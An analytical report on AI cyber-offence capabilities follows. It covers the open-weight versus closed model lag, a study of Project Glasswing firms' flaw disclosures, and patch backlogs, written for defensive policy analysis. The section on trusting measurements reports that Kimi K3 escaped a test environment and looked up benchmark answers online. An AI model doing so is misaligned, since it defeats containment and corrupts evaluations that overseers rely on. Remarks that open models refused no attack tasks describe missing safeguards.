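Moonshot's and AISI's results are compatible because they measured different skills. Moonshot tested the ability to exploit software flaws, whereas AISI tested attacks on whole networks and did not test exploit development. AISI did not test the unfiltered version, so its results cannot show how much difference filtering made. They do show that the released model, even with filtering, was at least as good at attacking networks as the best closed model of June.

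AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 but tested Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. An attacker who downloads Kimi would therefore have little need to retrain it to stop it refusing.

### A steady lag and a rising level

Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, well within AISI's July estimate. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" but that the skill available to everyone had risen. If the lag stays constant, freely available models will match each advance in closed models a fixed number of months later, so faster progress in closed models also means faster progress in the models attackers can download.

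Lyptus Research found that the length of cyber tasks the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models by the same 5.7 months. If neither figure changed, open-weight models would always handle tasks half as long as those the best models could. The table uses the same assumption and starts from the roughly three-hour tasks that the best models managed in early 2026.

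| Time since early 2026 | Best closed models | Best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 5.7 months | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| 11.4 months | 12 hours | 6 hours |

The ratio between the two columns never changes, but after less than a year, open-weight models can do tasks twice as long as any model could at the start. For a company with weak security, what open-weight models can do matters more than how far they trail closed ones, because its defences do not get stronger when the best closed model improves.

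The range results follow the same pattern. GLM-5.2, from June, stalled about a third of the way through The Last Ones. Kimi K3 finished it once in July, and by October Kimi K3.1 Pro could finish an attack on a better-protected network. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

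### How far to trust the measurements

The tests may underestimate what open-weight models can do. AISI did not tune its July set-up for these models, and it thinks this lowered their scores slightly. The time a model spends on a task can matter much more. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and tasks of 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million.

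Larger budgets would not necessarily shorten the lag, because they help closed models too. But open-weight models are often cheaper to run, and their users can retrain them for a particular kind of attack. A determined group could get better results from an open-weight model than a standard test shows, which would shorten the lag in practice.

Other problems make models look more dangerous than they are. Like AISI's earlier ranges, the new ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also deliberately built a way through both Doing Life networks, and neither network used cloud services, though many companies do.

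Models can also cheat on tests. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. AISI cut off internet access when it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The simplified networks probably distort the estimated lag between open and closed models less than they distort the estimates of skill, because both kinds of model faced the same conditions. This would not hold if one kind were much better at avoiding detection, which AISI's ranges do not measure. The lag estimates are also based on few models and tests, so a difference of a month or two between them means little.

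### From the lag to the defenders' lead

Defenders can have longer to prepare than the lag measured when a new open-weight model appears, because these models arrive in jumps. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June. In July, Kimi K3 was still well below the leading models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges, and its parameters were due to be released by 4 November. For attacks on networks, defenders' lead over anyone relying on a freely available model was therefore at most about seven months, measured from the announcement of Mythos Preview, or about five months, measured from the release of Mythos 5.

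Both periods are shorter than the nine months in the invented example of the browser maker and the water company. With a seven-month lead, the browser maker would finish three months early, and the water company would be exposed for eight months. With a five-month lead, the browser maker would finish one month early, and the water company would be exposed for ten months.

It is less certain when freely available models catch up with restricted ones at building exploits. In October, GLM-5.3 still scored below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's in-house test shows a large improvement in Kimi K3.1 Pro but does not compare it with Mythos Preview.

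Defenders' lead over ordinary attackers, such as criminal groups without their own AI researchers, ends at the latest when a comparable open-weight model is released. These attackers may get a comparable model earlier by another route. A few may need extra time after the release to find the hardware, since Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is far too large for an ordinary computer. Others can pay a company that hosts the model.

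States can be ahead of this schedule. A government with enough money, chips and researchers could train a model for its own agencies and never publish it. It might also obtain a domestic developer's model before the public release, or a more capable version that the developer decided not to publish. Moonshot trained one such version, a Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts, for its own test. Public measurements cover only models that outsiders can test, so they cannot show whether defenders are ahead of a state, or by how much.

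## What early access changed at the first Project Glasswing firms

The first Project Glasswing firms had until open-weight models caught up to prepare, but the length of that lag doesn't show how they used the time. The most direct test so far is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, which Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London published in November 2026. The paper uses public records to estimate how many more flaws these firms disclosed because they had Claude Mythos Preview. It also measures how quickly software makers fixed flaws and how often attackers exploited them.

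### Comparing growth in two groups of firms

Mosk estimated the effect of access to Mythos Preview using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group with access to the change in a group without it. The extra change in the group with access is the estimated effect. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit Mythos Preview with everything that changed after April 2026, although disclosures were already rising and firms everywhere were adopting other AI tools.

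The 13 firms with access are the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China, and since September 2025 it has refused companies with majority Chinese ownership, so none of the 267 could join at any point. They could still use Chinese AI models, so the study estimates what Mythos Preview added to other available tools rather than the value of having AI at all.

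Mosk counted how many flaws in each firm's products became public each month from October 2025 to September 2026.

| Flaws disclosed per month | Six months before launch | Six months after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with access, average per firm | 29.2 | 115.5 | 3.96 times |
| Chinese firms, total | 157.2 | 192.7 | 1.23 times |

The firms with access disclosed about 3.2 times as many flaws (3.96 ÷ 1.23) as they would have if their disclosures had grown only as fast as those of the Chinese firms.

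Microsoft and Google dominate that figure because they publish so many flaws. Mosk's main estimate gives each firm equal weight. It uses logarithms, which turn growth rates into numbers that can be subtracted, and the difference between the two groups comes to 0.784. Converting back gives

e^0.784 ≈ 2.19

so access raised disclosures by about 120%, or some 36 more flaws per firm each month.

Because there are only thirteen firms, Mosk also estimated the effect separately for each one and checked how much the results varied. That gives a 95% range for the increase of about 40% to about 240%. The estimate stays between 100% and 139% whichever single firm Mosk leaves out. Eleven of the twelve statistical methods in the appendix give a range that excludes zero effect.

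The method assumes that disclosures in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without Project Glasswing. Nobody can observe that, but Mosk looked for signs that it was false. The gap between the groups showed no clear trend in the months before access. As a placebo test, Mosk also repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier, and found a difference of about 3%, well within what chance would produce. The difference in the real data appeared in March 2026, a month before the announcement, but many partners were already using the model by then.

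### What kinds of flaws the firms disclosed

The extra disclosures would matter less if most were trivial, or if all were of a kind that older tools find easily. Mosk repeated the calculation for several kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Monthly average per firm with access, before launch | Estimated growth relative to Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 29.2 | 2.2 times |
| High-impact | 14.5 | 2.5 times |
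| Exploitable over a network without an account | 4.9 | 2.1 times |
| Memory-safety | 8.4 | 1.9 times |
| Complex weaknesses | 15.5 | 2.1 times |
| Present in many versions of a product | 19.1 | 1.8 times |

Memory-safety flaws are mistakes in how a program uses a computer's memory. AI models find them most easily because a crash can confirm that the flaw is real. No automatic test can confirm a complex weakness, such as a missing check on who may open a file, because the searcher has to understand what the software is supposed to do. The firms' counts of both kinds roughly doubled. "High-impact" covers every flaw whose damage score is above the median, so it is less selective than it sounds, but the firms were clearly not filling their lists with minor mistakes.

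The firms also don't seem to have been clearing a backlog. A software maker usually reserves a CVE number when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw. At the firms with access, the median time from reservation to publication fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of disclosures that had waited more than 90 days hardly changed. This evidence is only moderately good, because a firm that finds a flaw itself may not reserve a number until the fix is ready.

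The firms' own security teams found about 4 of the disclosed flaws per firm each month before access and 32 afterwards. Mosk considers this increase the most direct evidence that the model produced new information, but it accounts for only about a third of the total rise in disclosed flaws. Reports from outsiders rose from 18 to 54 per firm each month, and the rest of the rise came from flaws with no publicly named finder.

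Most of those outsiders did not have Mythos Preview. Access may have helped the firms check and publish outsiders' reports faster, but public AI tools had also improved. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that by March the Chrome security team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025. So part of the growth that the method attributes to access came from people without the model, and some of it would probably have happened anyway.

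### How much of the rise came from Mythos Preview

Anthropic chose firms with large security teams and plenty of money, which would probably have been among the first to use any good AI tool. Difference-in-differences accounts for lasting differences between the groups, such as their size, but not for a difference in how quickly they took up other tools during 2026.

The two firms with the most disclosures both had such tools. Google attributes its progress on Chrome to a bug-finding system it built around its own Gemini model in early 2026 and later opened to models from other developers. One early find was a flaw that had gone unfixed for more than 13 years. Two later versions of Chrome together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek's *Google’s Surge in Chrome Vulnerability Discoveries Likely Driven by AI* reports that Google's updates in early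 April credited the company with finding a handful of flaws, and that this number rose to 16 on 15 April, 21 on 28 April and 100 on 5 May. The timing fits both the launch of Project Glasswing and the growth of Google's own system.

Microsoft had access to Mythos Preview and also had its own system for finding flaws, MDASH, which combines several families of models. In May, Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) announced that MDASH had helped find 16 flaws in Windows. In July, Microsoft fixed at least 570 flaws in one monthly update, nearly three times the record it had set in June, according to Krebs on Security (2026). CyberScoop (2026) reports that Microsoft had warned customers to expect a large number of flaws as it used MDASH.

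Public records rarely show which model found a flaw. In an early count, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic and only one that explicitly credited Project Glasswing. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If that is right, the firms' extra finds came from the money and effort that accompanied the programme. The study cannot settle this because it measures membership of Project Glasswing, and members received the model, the credits and the attention together.

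Other Anthropic models could also explain part of the gap, since the Chinese firms could not use any of them. Mosk tested this by allowing for a separate change in disclosures from February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. The estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to 63%, and the firms' disclosures rose by 57% from February. That split is doubtful because only two months separated the release of Opus 4.6 from the launch of Project Glasswing, and partners were already using Mythos Preview in one of those months. An alternative calculation that gives more weight to firms with many disclosures attributes nearly all the growth to Mythos Preview.

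### Firms outside China

As a check, Mosk compared the 13 firms with 26 large companies outside China that were not members at the launch, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks. These companies resemble the Glasswing partners more closely than a Chinese router maker does, and they had access to the same public AI models. But some may have gained early access when Anthropic expanded the programme in June, so the comparison has to stop in May.

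This comparison gives an estimate of 0.339 on the logarithmic scale, an increase of about 40%. The 95% range just includes zero under Mosk's usual measure of uncertainty, but excludes it under the method based on separate estimates for each firm. The figure may be smaller because large firms outside China were also finding more flaws with public tools, and it may also reflect the shorter period. Compared with the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms' disclosures were only 27% above their February level in the first month of access and 68% above it in the second, and the gap generally grew after that.

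Anthropic notes that the software industry's convention is to disclose a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner, so many flaws that the partners found in April would not have become public by the end of May. The comparison with firms outside China is probably fairer, but it ends before much of the effect could appear.

The effect of early access becomes hard to isolate after June, as the figures for individual firms show. The table gives average monthly disclosures from Mosk's appendix, where the pre-launch period starts in January 2024.

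| Firm | Group | Before launch | April and May | June to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Glasswing | 99.6 | 177.5 | 592.2 |
| Google | Glasswing | 70.0 | 267.0 | 671.0 |
| Apple | Glasswing | 56.3 | 59.0 | 128.8 |
| Linux Foundation | Glasswing | 8.9 | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Oracle | Outside China | 27.9 | 67.0 | 718.5 |
| Adobe | Outside China | 64.1 | 52.5 | 143.8 |
| Intel | Outside China | 25.5 | 13.0 | 17.8 |
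| Huawei | Chinese | 18.6 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

Oracle's disclosures of flaws grew about 26-fold, more than those of any Glasswing firm in the table. Anthropic has not named the organisations it added in June, so outsiders cannot tell whether Oracle had the model. Intel, Qualcomm and the security company Fortinet disclosed fewer flaws than before. The Linux Foundation had access, but it made little visible difference there.

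The wider surge also continued after May. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious flaws in June and 2,500 in July at the 21 organisations it tracks, compared with a monthly record of roughly 490 before Mythos Preview. Unlike Mosk's study, this count has no comparison group, so it does not show what caused the increase.

Disclosures kept growing after Mosk's study period. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers every organisation that issues CVE numbers, shows the monthly total rising from an average of about 4,000 in 2025 to 14,922 in September 2026 and 17,223 in November. Comparing those totals with Mosk's figures suggests that the 13 firms supplied only about a fifth of the increase between June and September. Most of the increase came from other organisations, though not from the Chinese firms. The comparison with China may therefore reflect other differences between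 Chinese firms and the rest of the world, as well as access to Mythos Preview.

### How Chinese disclosure rules could affect the result

Since 2021, unusually strict rules have required Chinese firms to report flaws in their products to the government within two days and barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. If officials had quietly restricted disclosure further after April, the Chinese figures would have fallen, and access to Mythos Preview would look more useful than it was.

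Mosk found no sign of a clampdown on publishing flaws in Chinese products. After the launch, Chinese firms published 62 flaws a month in their own products, up from 46. Independent organisations, which can issue a CVE number without the firm's cooperation, published 123 a month, up from 99. The number of independent researchers credited with flaws in Chinese products also rose, from 50 a month to 57. A general clampdown is therefore unlikely, though these checks would miss flaws that officials kept out of every public database.

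The Chinese group also includes many small firms. The average member disclosed less than one flaw a month before the launch, and five companies, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. When Mosk used only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, the estimated effect of access fell from 120% to about 90%. The effect is still large, so the small firms do not explain most of it.

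Counts of flaws can mislead because publication practices can change quickly and the same flaw can be counted twice. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that only 24 of the 100 most prolific issuers of CVE numbers had recently begun issuing them faster, and it stresses that people decide what to publish and when. Krebs on Security's *A Record-Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026) reports that in June Microsoft's security guide stopped listing flaws in Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome and Microsoft's Edge, because there were so many. Mosk reduces one source of double counting by assigning a flaw in an application to the application's maker rather than to the maker of the operating system it runs on.

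The firms with access very probably disclosed more flaws because of what they gained in 2026. The best estimates of the increase range from about 40% to 120%, depending on the comparison group and the period. It remains uncertain how much of the increase required Mythos Preview rather than other models and a larger budget.

### Repair times for disclosed flaws

A sudden rise in discoveries could overwhelm the people who write and test patches. Mosk looked for signs of slower patching in reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' findings to software makers. The programme records when it reported each flaw and publishes the details once a fix is available, so its reports form a steady sample that doesn't depend on what a firm finds with its own model.

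The sample contains 658 flaws from 116 software makers, reported between October 2025 and June 2026. Glasswing firms seem to have fixed theirs slightly faster than before, relative to other firms outside China, but the difference could be due to chance. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The estimated change in the share of fixes that arrived within 90 days is much less precise, with a 95% range from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 55.

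Mosk also examined Linux distributions, which are ready-made versions of the operating system, such as Debian and Ubuntu. Their teams collect fixes from many software projects and pass them to users. These teams did not have Mythos Preview, so many fixes arriving at once could have overwhelmed them. Their median time to ship a fix for a Glasswing firm's flaw stayed at one day. The share of fixes they shipped within 90 days may have fallen, but by no more than about 11 percentage points.

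Both measures cover only flaws that became public. A firm normally discloses a flaw when it has a patch, so the flaws that are hardest to fix may never enter the data. A security team could publish its easy fixes as quickly as ever while its backlog of difficult ones grew. Such a backlog is plausible, because the study implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, whereas Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious flaws found by its partners in the first weeks. If many of those flaws are still unpatched, the firms discovered far more than their disclosures show, and repair is limiting their progress.

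### Outside researchers moved to other software

Many large software makers run bug bounty programmes, which pay outside researchers for each valid report. If a firm finds a flaw first with its own model, outside researchers can no longer earn a bounty for it. Early access could therefore drive away people who had been helping to protect the firm's products.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. On average, 14% of a researcher's findings that year were in Glasswing firms' products, but for 981 researchers the share was more than half. Mosk compared how output changed after the launch between researchers who had specialised more in these products and those who had specialised less.

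Researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than we would expect from researchers without that specialisation. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the products of other companies outside China, and were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. The change was small for most people because few researchers find flaws every month. On average, each of the 981 specialists reported about one fewer flaw in Glasswing products every two years.

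Outsiders' reports to the same firms still tripled, but most of the increase came from newcomers who had no credited findings in 2024 and so were not among the researchers Mosk followed. Established specialists appear to have moved elsewhere while new people arrived, many of them perhaps using public AI models.

The case that Mythos Preview caused the move is weaker than the case that it increased disclosures. Specialists' reports on Glasswing products, relative to those of other researchers, were already declining gradually during 2025, so Mosk accepts that some of the later fall may continue that trend. Google also changed its Chrome bounty programme after the flood of reports in March, to favour findings that add to what its own team discovers. Researchers may have responded to the new rules rather than to Mythos Preview itself.

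Outside researchers faced strong competition from Google's own search for flaws in Chrome. SecurityWeek reports that outsiders found only 10 of the roughly 90 high-severity flaws fixed in one Chrome release. If experienced researchers now spend more time on other companies' software, some of the benefit of early access reaches firms that don't have it. It is unclear how large that benefit is, because the increase in these researchers' total output is so uncertain.

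### A smaller share of flaws exploited

Attackers read disclosures too, so publishing twice as many flaws could give them twice as many to exploit. To check whether this happened, Mosk used lists of exploited flaws kept by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and by VulnCheck. The table shows the share of Glasswing firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited before the launch, and how that share changed relative to each comparison group. The starting shares differ because the comparison with firms outside China goes back to January 2024.

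| Attackers exploited the flaw | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large firms outside China |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month of disclosure | 1.42% before; fell by 0.92 points | 1.64% before; fell by 0.61 points, possibly by chance |
| Within three months | 1.73% before; fell by 0.78 points, possibly by chance | 1.89% before; fell by 1.24 points |
| By the day of disclosure (zero-days) | 1.20% before; fell by 0.85 points | 1.42% before; fell by 0.87 points |

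Compared with the Chinese firms, the share of vulnerabilities exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. The share that were zero-days fell by 60% to 70% in both comparisons. Zero-days are especially harmful. Research that Mosk cites found that they stay unpatched for a median of nine days even after someone detects an attack.

Exploitation is rare, so these percentages depend on very few cases. In the study's main period, attackers exploited 59 of the Glasswing firms' flaws and eight of the Chinese firms' within three months of disclosure. Investigators also notice attacks on Chinese products much later. For flaws published before the launch, the median time from disclosure to the first public evidence of exploitation was 175 days for Chinese firms and zero days for Glasswing firms. A window of one to three months therefore misses most attacks on Chinese products. The large firms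 outside China are a better comparison, because investigators detect attacks on their products almost as quickly as attacks on the Glasswing firms' products.

The *number* of exploited flaws is a better measure of whether attackers did less harm, and it did not change measurably. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Extra disclosures can lower the share of flaws that are exploited without preventing any attacks. The figures below are invented.

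| Situation | Flaws disclosed | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| More disclosures, same number of attacks | 1,200 | 6 | 0.5% |
| More disclosures, half as many attacks | 1,200 | 3 | 0.25% |
| More disclosures, 50% more attacks | 1,200 | 9 | 0.75% |

The share falls after access in all three situations, even when attackers exploit more flaws than before. In the second row, it falls by two thirds only because the firms added 800 unattacked flaws to the total. Mosk calls this dilution and concludes that it explains the lower share.

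The real figures fit that explanation reasonably well. Compared with firms outside China, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about two thirds. If attacks had not changed, that rise would have lowered the share exploited by 40%. The measured fall over three months was larger, at about two thirds, but 40% is well within its margin of error.

An unchanged number of exploited flaws is still some good news for defenders, because the firms published many more flaws and there is no sign that attackers exploited the additional ones. But the estimate is too imprecise to show that attacks stayed level. For exploitation within three months, the 95% range runs from a fall of 68% to a rise of 38%. For exploitation within one month, the range includes a rise of more than 100%. The count also covers only flaws published by the end of May, before the largest wave of disclosures.

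Two other measures suggest that the extra flaws were not harmless. The number with public exploit code, which makes attacks easier for anyone who finds it, rose by about two thirds, in line with disclosures. The new flaws also scored as high as the old ones on EPSS, a widely used estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. Early EPSS scores depend heavily on a flaw's visible features, so they may be wrong about what attackers will do. Attackers may also have had more usable flaws than they had time to exploit, in which case they could still use some of the extra ones later against unpatched machines.

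### Whether early access prevented attacks

Supporters of early access hope for pre-emption, in which defenders find and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have discovered and used. Mosk comes close to claiming this in the abstract: "Frontier AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them". But in the section on attackers, Mosk calls the fall in the share of flaws exploited "suggestive rather than established" and states that the evidence does not show pre-emption.

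Both statements can be true. Attackers were not known to be using the extra flaws, which is necessary for pre-emption but would also be true if no attacker was ever going to find them.

The fall in the share of zero-days is also weak evidence of pre-emption. Security teams often learn of a zero-day because they detect an attack. A model that searches code finds flaws without needing an attack to reveal them. Adding thousands of these flaws to the total lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically, even if attackers use as many zero-days as before.

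Pre-emption should reduce the number of zero-days in Glasswing firms' products, but so far that number has not measurably changed. This does not show that pre-emption failed, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days that came to light between April and September. A reduction would appear only later, as attackers used up their existing stock and found it harder to replace.

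Any effect would also be hard to detect at first. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, or 24 in six months. A count of that size commonly varies by about five in either direction by chance, so even a fall of a third, to 16, would barely stand out. The comparison with firms outside China is weaker still, because two months of disclosures contain only about eight zero-days.

More time will help only partly. Researchers will be able to follow each flaw for longer and count more zero-days, but more firms will also have used comparable models, so it will be harder to find a comparison group that has not. A sustained fall in zero-days at the Glasswing firms would be the clearest sign of pre-emption, especially if firms that gained access later did not see the same fall.

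## Whether fixes reach the organisations at risk

The Project Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws than before, but early access protects an organisation only if the fixes reach its machines. Delays can build up while people check and report a flaw, write the patch and install it.

### From discovery to patch

By 22 May 2026, about 50 organisations using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the organisations had patched. It withholds details until users have had time to install the fixes. Schneier on Security objected that outsiders therefore have to take the results on trust.

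Anthropic published more about open-source software, where it searched over 1,000 projects itself. The table shows what happened to the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical.

| Stage | Flaws by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
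| Patched | 75 |

False alarms explain little of the drop, since 91% of the flaws that people checked were real. Most of the remaining flaws were still waiting to be checked. Anthropic and six outside security firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, though that average presumably covers only those already patched.

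Anthropic said the number of patches was low because most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the people who handle reports were already overloaded. Later figures help to distinguish between these explanations. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the May totals for flaws of every severity, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November.

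| Open-source flaws of every severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,500. The total reported grew by about 650 a month, while maintainers patched about 100. How recent the reports are no longer explains the gap, because even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, more than 900 of those early reports would still have no known patch after five months. Some of them were probably duplicates or mistakes.

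VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower total of 217 fixes, only 15 of them added since September. These numbers come from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. Anthropic publishes a finding's details there only after its disclosure window closes, so the ledger probably lags behind the total of 629. In September, VulnCheck noted that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches, which suggests that patching continued at a fairly steady rate.

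VulnCheck also compares the number of fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, but maintainers have not received reports of most of them, so the comparison mainly reflects how slowly Anthropic can check its findings. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, likewise concludes that some of the criticism is sound and some misreads the figures.

Maintainers also spend time on reports that lead to no fix. Anthropic puts its share of valid findings at 94.2%, but *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. The outside firms that judge validity had not checked 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), curl's lead maintainer had assessed 34 of the 45 reports received from Anthropic by early November. Nineteen of those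 34 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Other projects may get more useful reports, because curl's code had already been searched so many times.

In October Anthropic said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It launched a scanner that open-source maintainers can run on request, which gets findings to them sooner but leaves them to check the results. In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026) writes as a Linux packager, someone who prepares other people's software for users to install. Górny describes maintainers who must decide whether each flaw matters and whether a proposed fix would break something else. When a maintainer can no longer cope, the work falls on people whose software depends on that project.

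Companies can patch their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster largely because they did not have to wait for volunteers. Many Glasswing partners also own the code they search, so the open-source figures probably understate how quickly these partners can write patches.

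### How long the backlog could take to clear

The estimate of about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 Glasswing firms in Mosk's study gives a rough idea of how long 10,000 serious flaws would take:

10,000 ÷ 470 ≈ 21 months

For attacks on networks, defenders led attackers who rely on open-weight models by about seven months at most. If the firms disclosed 470 flaws a month, they would disclose about 3,300 in that time, a third of the total. This estimate would change a great deal under different assumptions.

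| Assumption | Disclosed per month | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 13 firms' extra disclosures count | 470 | 21 months |
| The same, but a fifth of the 10,000 are duplicates or false alarms | 470 | 17 months |
| All 50 partners disclose as many extra flaws as the 13 firms' average | 1,800 | Under 6 months |

The calculation compares different groups, since about 50 partners found the 10,000 flaws and only 13 firms made the 470 disclosures. The last row overcorrects for this, because the 13 include Microsoft and Google, which disclose far more than most firms. Partners that use the same component may also have each counted the same flaw.

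Some flaws never appear in public records. A company that fixes its own online service has no update for customers to install, so it may publish nothing. KIberblick points out that outsiders can't see such fixes. If these fixes are common, the partners are clearing the backlog faster than their disclosures suggest.

Microsoft and Google also disclosed far more flaws per month in the summer than in April and May, so a six-month average understates their later pace. But partners kept searching after May, which added to the backlog. The 470 disclosures include flaws of every severity, while the 10,000 are all high or critical. The calculation therefore cannot predict when the backlog would be cleared, but it does make it likely that many serious flaws were still open when the lead ended, unless the partners fixed most of them without publishing anything.

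*What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, Microsoft, 2026) finds that real attacks concentrate on a small share of published flaws. Of 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two. Defenders could gain a lot by fixing the right few hundred flaws first, but they can't reliably predict which ones attackers will choose. Attackers also may not yet have found the flaws they haven't exploited.

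### Why patches wait to be installed

A finished patch may not be in the version that people use. Developers usually fix the newest version of their code first and must then copy the fix into older versions they still support. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses research into "backport gaps", where the fix was never copied. These gaps used to be very hard to find but are now easy to find. Attackers who read the public fix can look for them too.

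The next delay is at the organisation that uses the software. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone describe "trailing-edge" organisations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They argue that the usual debate about whether AI favours attack or defence overlooks these organisations because it assumes that defenders will spend more as the threat grows, when many do so only after an attack.

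That neglect may have been a reasonable gamble. There were many more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, and each attack took a lot of human work, so most poorly protected companies escaped notice. A British government survey that the two researchers cite found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login.

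Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection because attackers can hand more of the work to a model, people with less training can attempt attacks, and investigators may find it harder to identify who was responsible. As the cost of each attack falls, more companies become worth attacking.

Attacks should also come sooner after a disclosure, because models can help attackers turn the description of a flaw into an exploit and search for machines that still have the flaw. Attackers can use a patch to find similar flaws in nearby code. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, and within days Chinese state attackers were exploiting a related flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed.

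Past attacks show that organisations can remain exposed after a patch is released. In 2017 WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, although two months earlier Microsoft had released a patch that would have stopped it. In the same year the American credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw and started patching at once, but overlooked an old web application. Attackers used that application to steal records on about 148 million people. Auditors had already told Equifax to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its systems.

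Better models could help with some of this. They can list an organisation's software, identify the machines that a new flaw affects and spot suspicious activity on a network. But each organisation has to connect such tools to its own mixture of systems, which takes money and staff that trailing-edge organisations lack.

Murphy and Stone thought in 2025 that writing fixes was rarely the main delay. Google's Project Zero team gives software makers a deadline, usually 90 days, before it publishes the details of a flaw, and they had fixed about 97% of the flaws it reported in time. Anthropic's open-source figures suggest that this no longer holds for volunteer projects that receive far more reports. In those projects, writing the fix now adds a delay before the customer's own delay in installing it.

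Customers often take months to install patches. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports on an analysis by the credit-rating agency Moody's, which found a median time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting and 107 days for others. The data come from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years, so they show how organisations behaved before Project Glasswing.

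If defenders had a seven-month lead and the median wait to install a patch was 107 days, a software maker would have to release its patch within about the first three and a half months for half its customers to install it before attackers got a comparable model. The slower half would still be exposed at that point.

According to the security company Rapid7, 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Attackers do not reach every vulnerable machine in that week, so installing a patch after a month still prevents later attacks. But an organisation that cuts its patching delay from three months to six weeks would still be exposed when most exploitation begins.

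Murphy and Stone recommend five changes for slow organisations:

- Give one senior person the authority to approve urgent security changes.
- Consider suppliers' security records before buying their products.
- Set a target for installing critical patches and measure performance against it.
- Use AI to review the organisation's own code, starting with anything exposed to the internet.
- Keep a complete list of machines and software.

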